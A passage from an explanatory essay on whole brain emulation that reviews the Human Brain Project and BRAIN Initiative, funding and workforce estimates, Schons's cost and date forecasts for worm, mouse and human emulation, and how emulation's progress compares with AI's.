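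The European Union launched the Human Brain Project, which had related goals, in 2013 with a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years. In July 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter threatening to boycott the project. They criticised its management and its narrow scope, especially a decision to drop much of the research on cognition from the core programme. Many also thought it was too early to simulate a whole human brain with so little data about its parts. A mediation committee agreed with much of the criticism in 2015. The project then replaced its leadership and focused more on brain atlases, software and computing services for other researchers. When it ended in 2023, it had cost around €600 million and had not produced a working simulation of a human brain.

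Markram's 2009 promise clearly failed, but that failure is weaker evidence about the roadmap. The project never planned to scan one person's brain at the resolution needed to see synapses, so even success would have produced a simulation of a typical brain. The failure does support one of Sandberg and Bostrom's warnings, that money does less to fill gaps in neuroscience than to expand scanning and computing facilities.

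### Money and people since 2008

The United States launched its BRAIN Initiative in 2013, mainly to develop better tools for studying the brain. Its budget at the National Institutes of Health peaked at $680 million in 2023 and fell to $402 million the next year. Although the initiative's purpose is not emulation, much of its work is useful for it, including recording methods, catalogues of cell types and the $150 million BRAIN CONNECTS programme.

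*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* puts worldwide funding for basic neuroscience at roughly $0.5 billion a year over the past 20 years. That figure must use a narrow definition, since the BRAIN Initiative alone received more than that in 2023. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives a guess of the low tens of millions of dollars a year for work specifically on emulation.

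The workforce is just as hard to count. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, and probably fewer than 5,000 including those in overlapping parts of neuroscience, hardware and software. Thirty million dollars divided among 500 people is $60,000 each, which would barely cover salaries, without equipment such as microscopes. Either far fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, or most of them are paid from ordinary neuroscience budgets.

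The roadmap's largest hardware budget was $1 billion, which Sandberg and Bostrom labelled a "Manhattan project". This did not include scanning. At the memo's price of $0.5 million to $10 million per electron microscope, their fleet of a thousand would cost $500 million to $10 billion, excluding staff. Nobody has spent close to these sums on emulating a human brain.

### A wrong forecast or an unfunded project

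Supporters of emulation can reasonably say that nobody has tried the plan. Where governments and foundations did pay for large efforts, researchers often succeeded. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes the MICrONS wiring diagram of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain as something people had long thought impossible. Sandberg and Bostrom also expected major companies to invest only after the key technologies had been solidly demonstrated, so a shortage of early funding is consistent with their account.

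A sceptic can answer that the best-funded technologies fell furthest behind. Chip makers had enormous budgets, so a lack of money cannot explain why memory and supercomputers missed their projections. The Human Brain Project had hundreds of millions of euros and still did not have enough data. A lack of money is an even weaker explanation for the slow progress on the worm, because its wiring diagram is forty years old and a better model would cost far less than anything planned for a mouse.

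Both sides are right about different parts of the roadmap. The hardware trends were wrong. The slow progress towards scanning a whole brain is mostly due to a lack of money, because the microscopes came fairly close to the projected speed and nobody bought a thousand of them. For inferring function, there isn't yet enough evidence to choose between the two explanations. A well-funded worm or fly project could do a lot to settle the question. It would cost far less than a human scan, so the failure to fund one is harder to excuse than the failure to fund a human emulation.

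### Current estimates

Schons, who led the 2025 report, has published the most specific recent estimates. All are rough, and those for mice and humans depend on first succeeding with a smaller brain.

| Target | Cost | Date | How far off the estimate could easily be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal with under a million neurons | About $100 million | 2029–2034 | Not given |
| Mouse | About $1 billion | 2030s | Ten times the cost, ten years later |
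| Human | Tens of billions of dollars | Late 2040s | Ten times the cost, 20 to 50 years later |

Schons's date for the first human emulation is close to the roadmap's, but the agreement means little. Sandberg and Bostrom extrapolated their date from trends in computer prices, while Schons considers data and funding the main constraints. His margin of error extends to the 2090s.

Schons's cost figure for a complete emulation is optimistic too, because it assumes that the methods will become much cheaper. He estimates that the first human wiring diagram alone would cost about $100 billion at current equipment prices, even with proofreading almost fully automated. Mapping a human brain for $1 billion would require a cost of about one cent per neuron. Proofreading a single mouse neuron now costs around $1,000.

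Schons expects researchers to combine data from many individuals to make these first emulations. The result would be a generic human brain without any particular person's memories, so it would not meet the roadmap's criterion for an individual emulation, which many readers hoped for.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* is more sceptical about the usefulness of emulation but broadly accepts Schons's dates. The memo adds that most estimates describe a brain with fixed synapses, which could behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not learn. Nobody knows whether discovering the rules by which synapses change would take closer to a million laboratory measurements, costing about $100 million, or a hundred million, costing $5–10 billion.

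The memo's scanning costs vary just as widely. It estimates that imaging a human brain with electron microscopes would take about 190,000 machine-years and cost around $100 billion. Expansion microscopy might take 16,000 machine-years and cost $4 billion, but only if engineers can combine the fine detail of LICONN with much faster optics, which they have not yet done. The author used the AI model Claude extensively for these calculations, so the figures are best read as order-of-magnitude estimates.

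Better AI may bring the dates forward less than one might expect. Schons argues that software cannot eliminate the time needed to preserve, stain and image tissue, and that a long series of such steps can fail at many points. The memo covers a more extreme case, in which artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work, already exists. Its author thinks a human emulation would still take at least six months and about $10 billion if everything worked the first time, and more realistically over a year.

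### The comparison with AI

Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation had a well-defined goal, whereas for AI they saw no "clear metric of how far we are from success". They also thought human-level AI would remove some of the reasons for emulation but could speed up neuroscience. AI has since advanced much further than emulation. The memo predicts AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, which is earlier than Schons's dates for human emulation. AI has also helped neuroscience, as they thought it might, by transforming the tracing of neurons. They were right about the difficulty of measuring progress in AI, but they overestimated how well it could be measured in emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the field still has no standard way to evaluate an emulation and does not know which biological details one needs. Researchers can count the voxels they have scanned and the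 neurons they have simulated, but they cannot say what fraction of the work remains.
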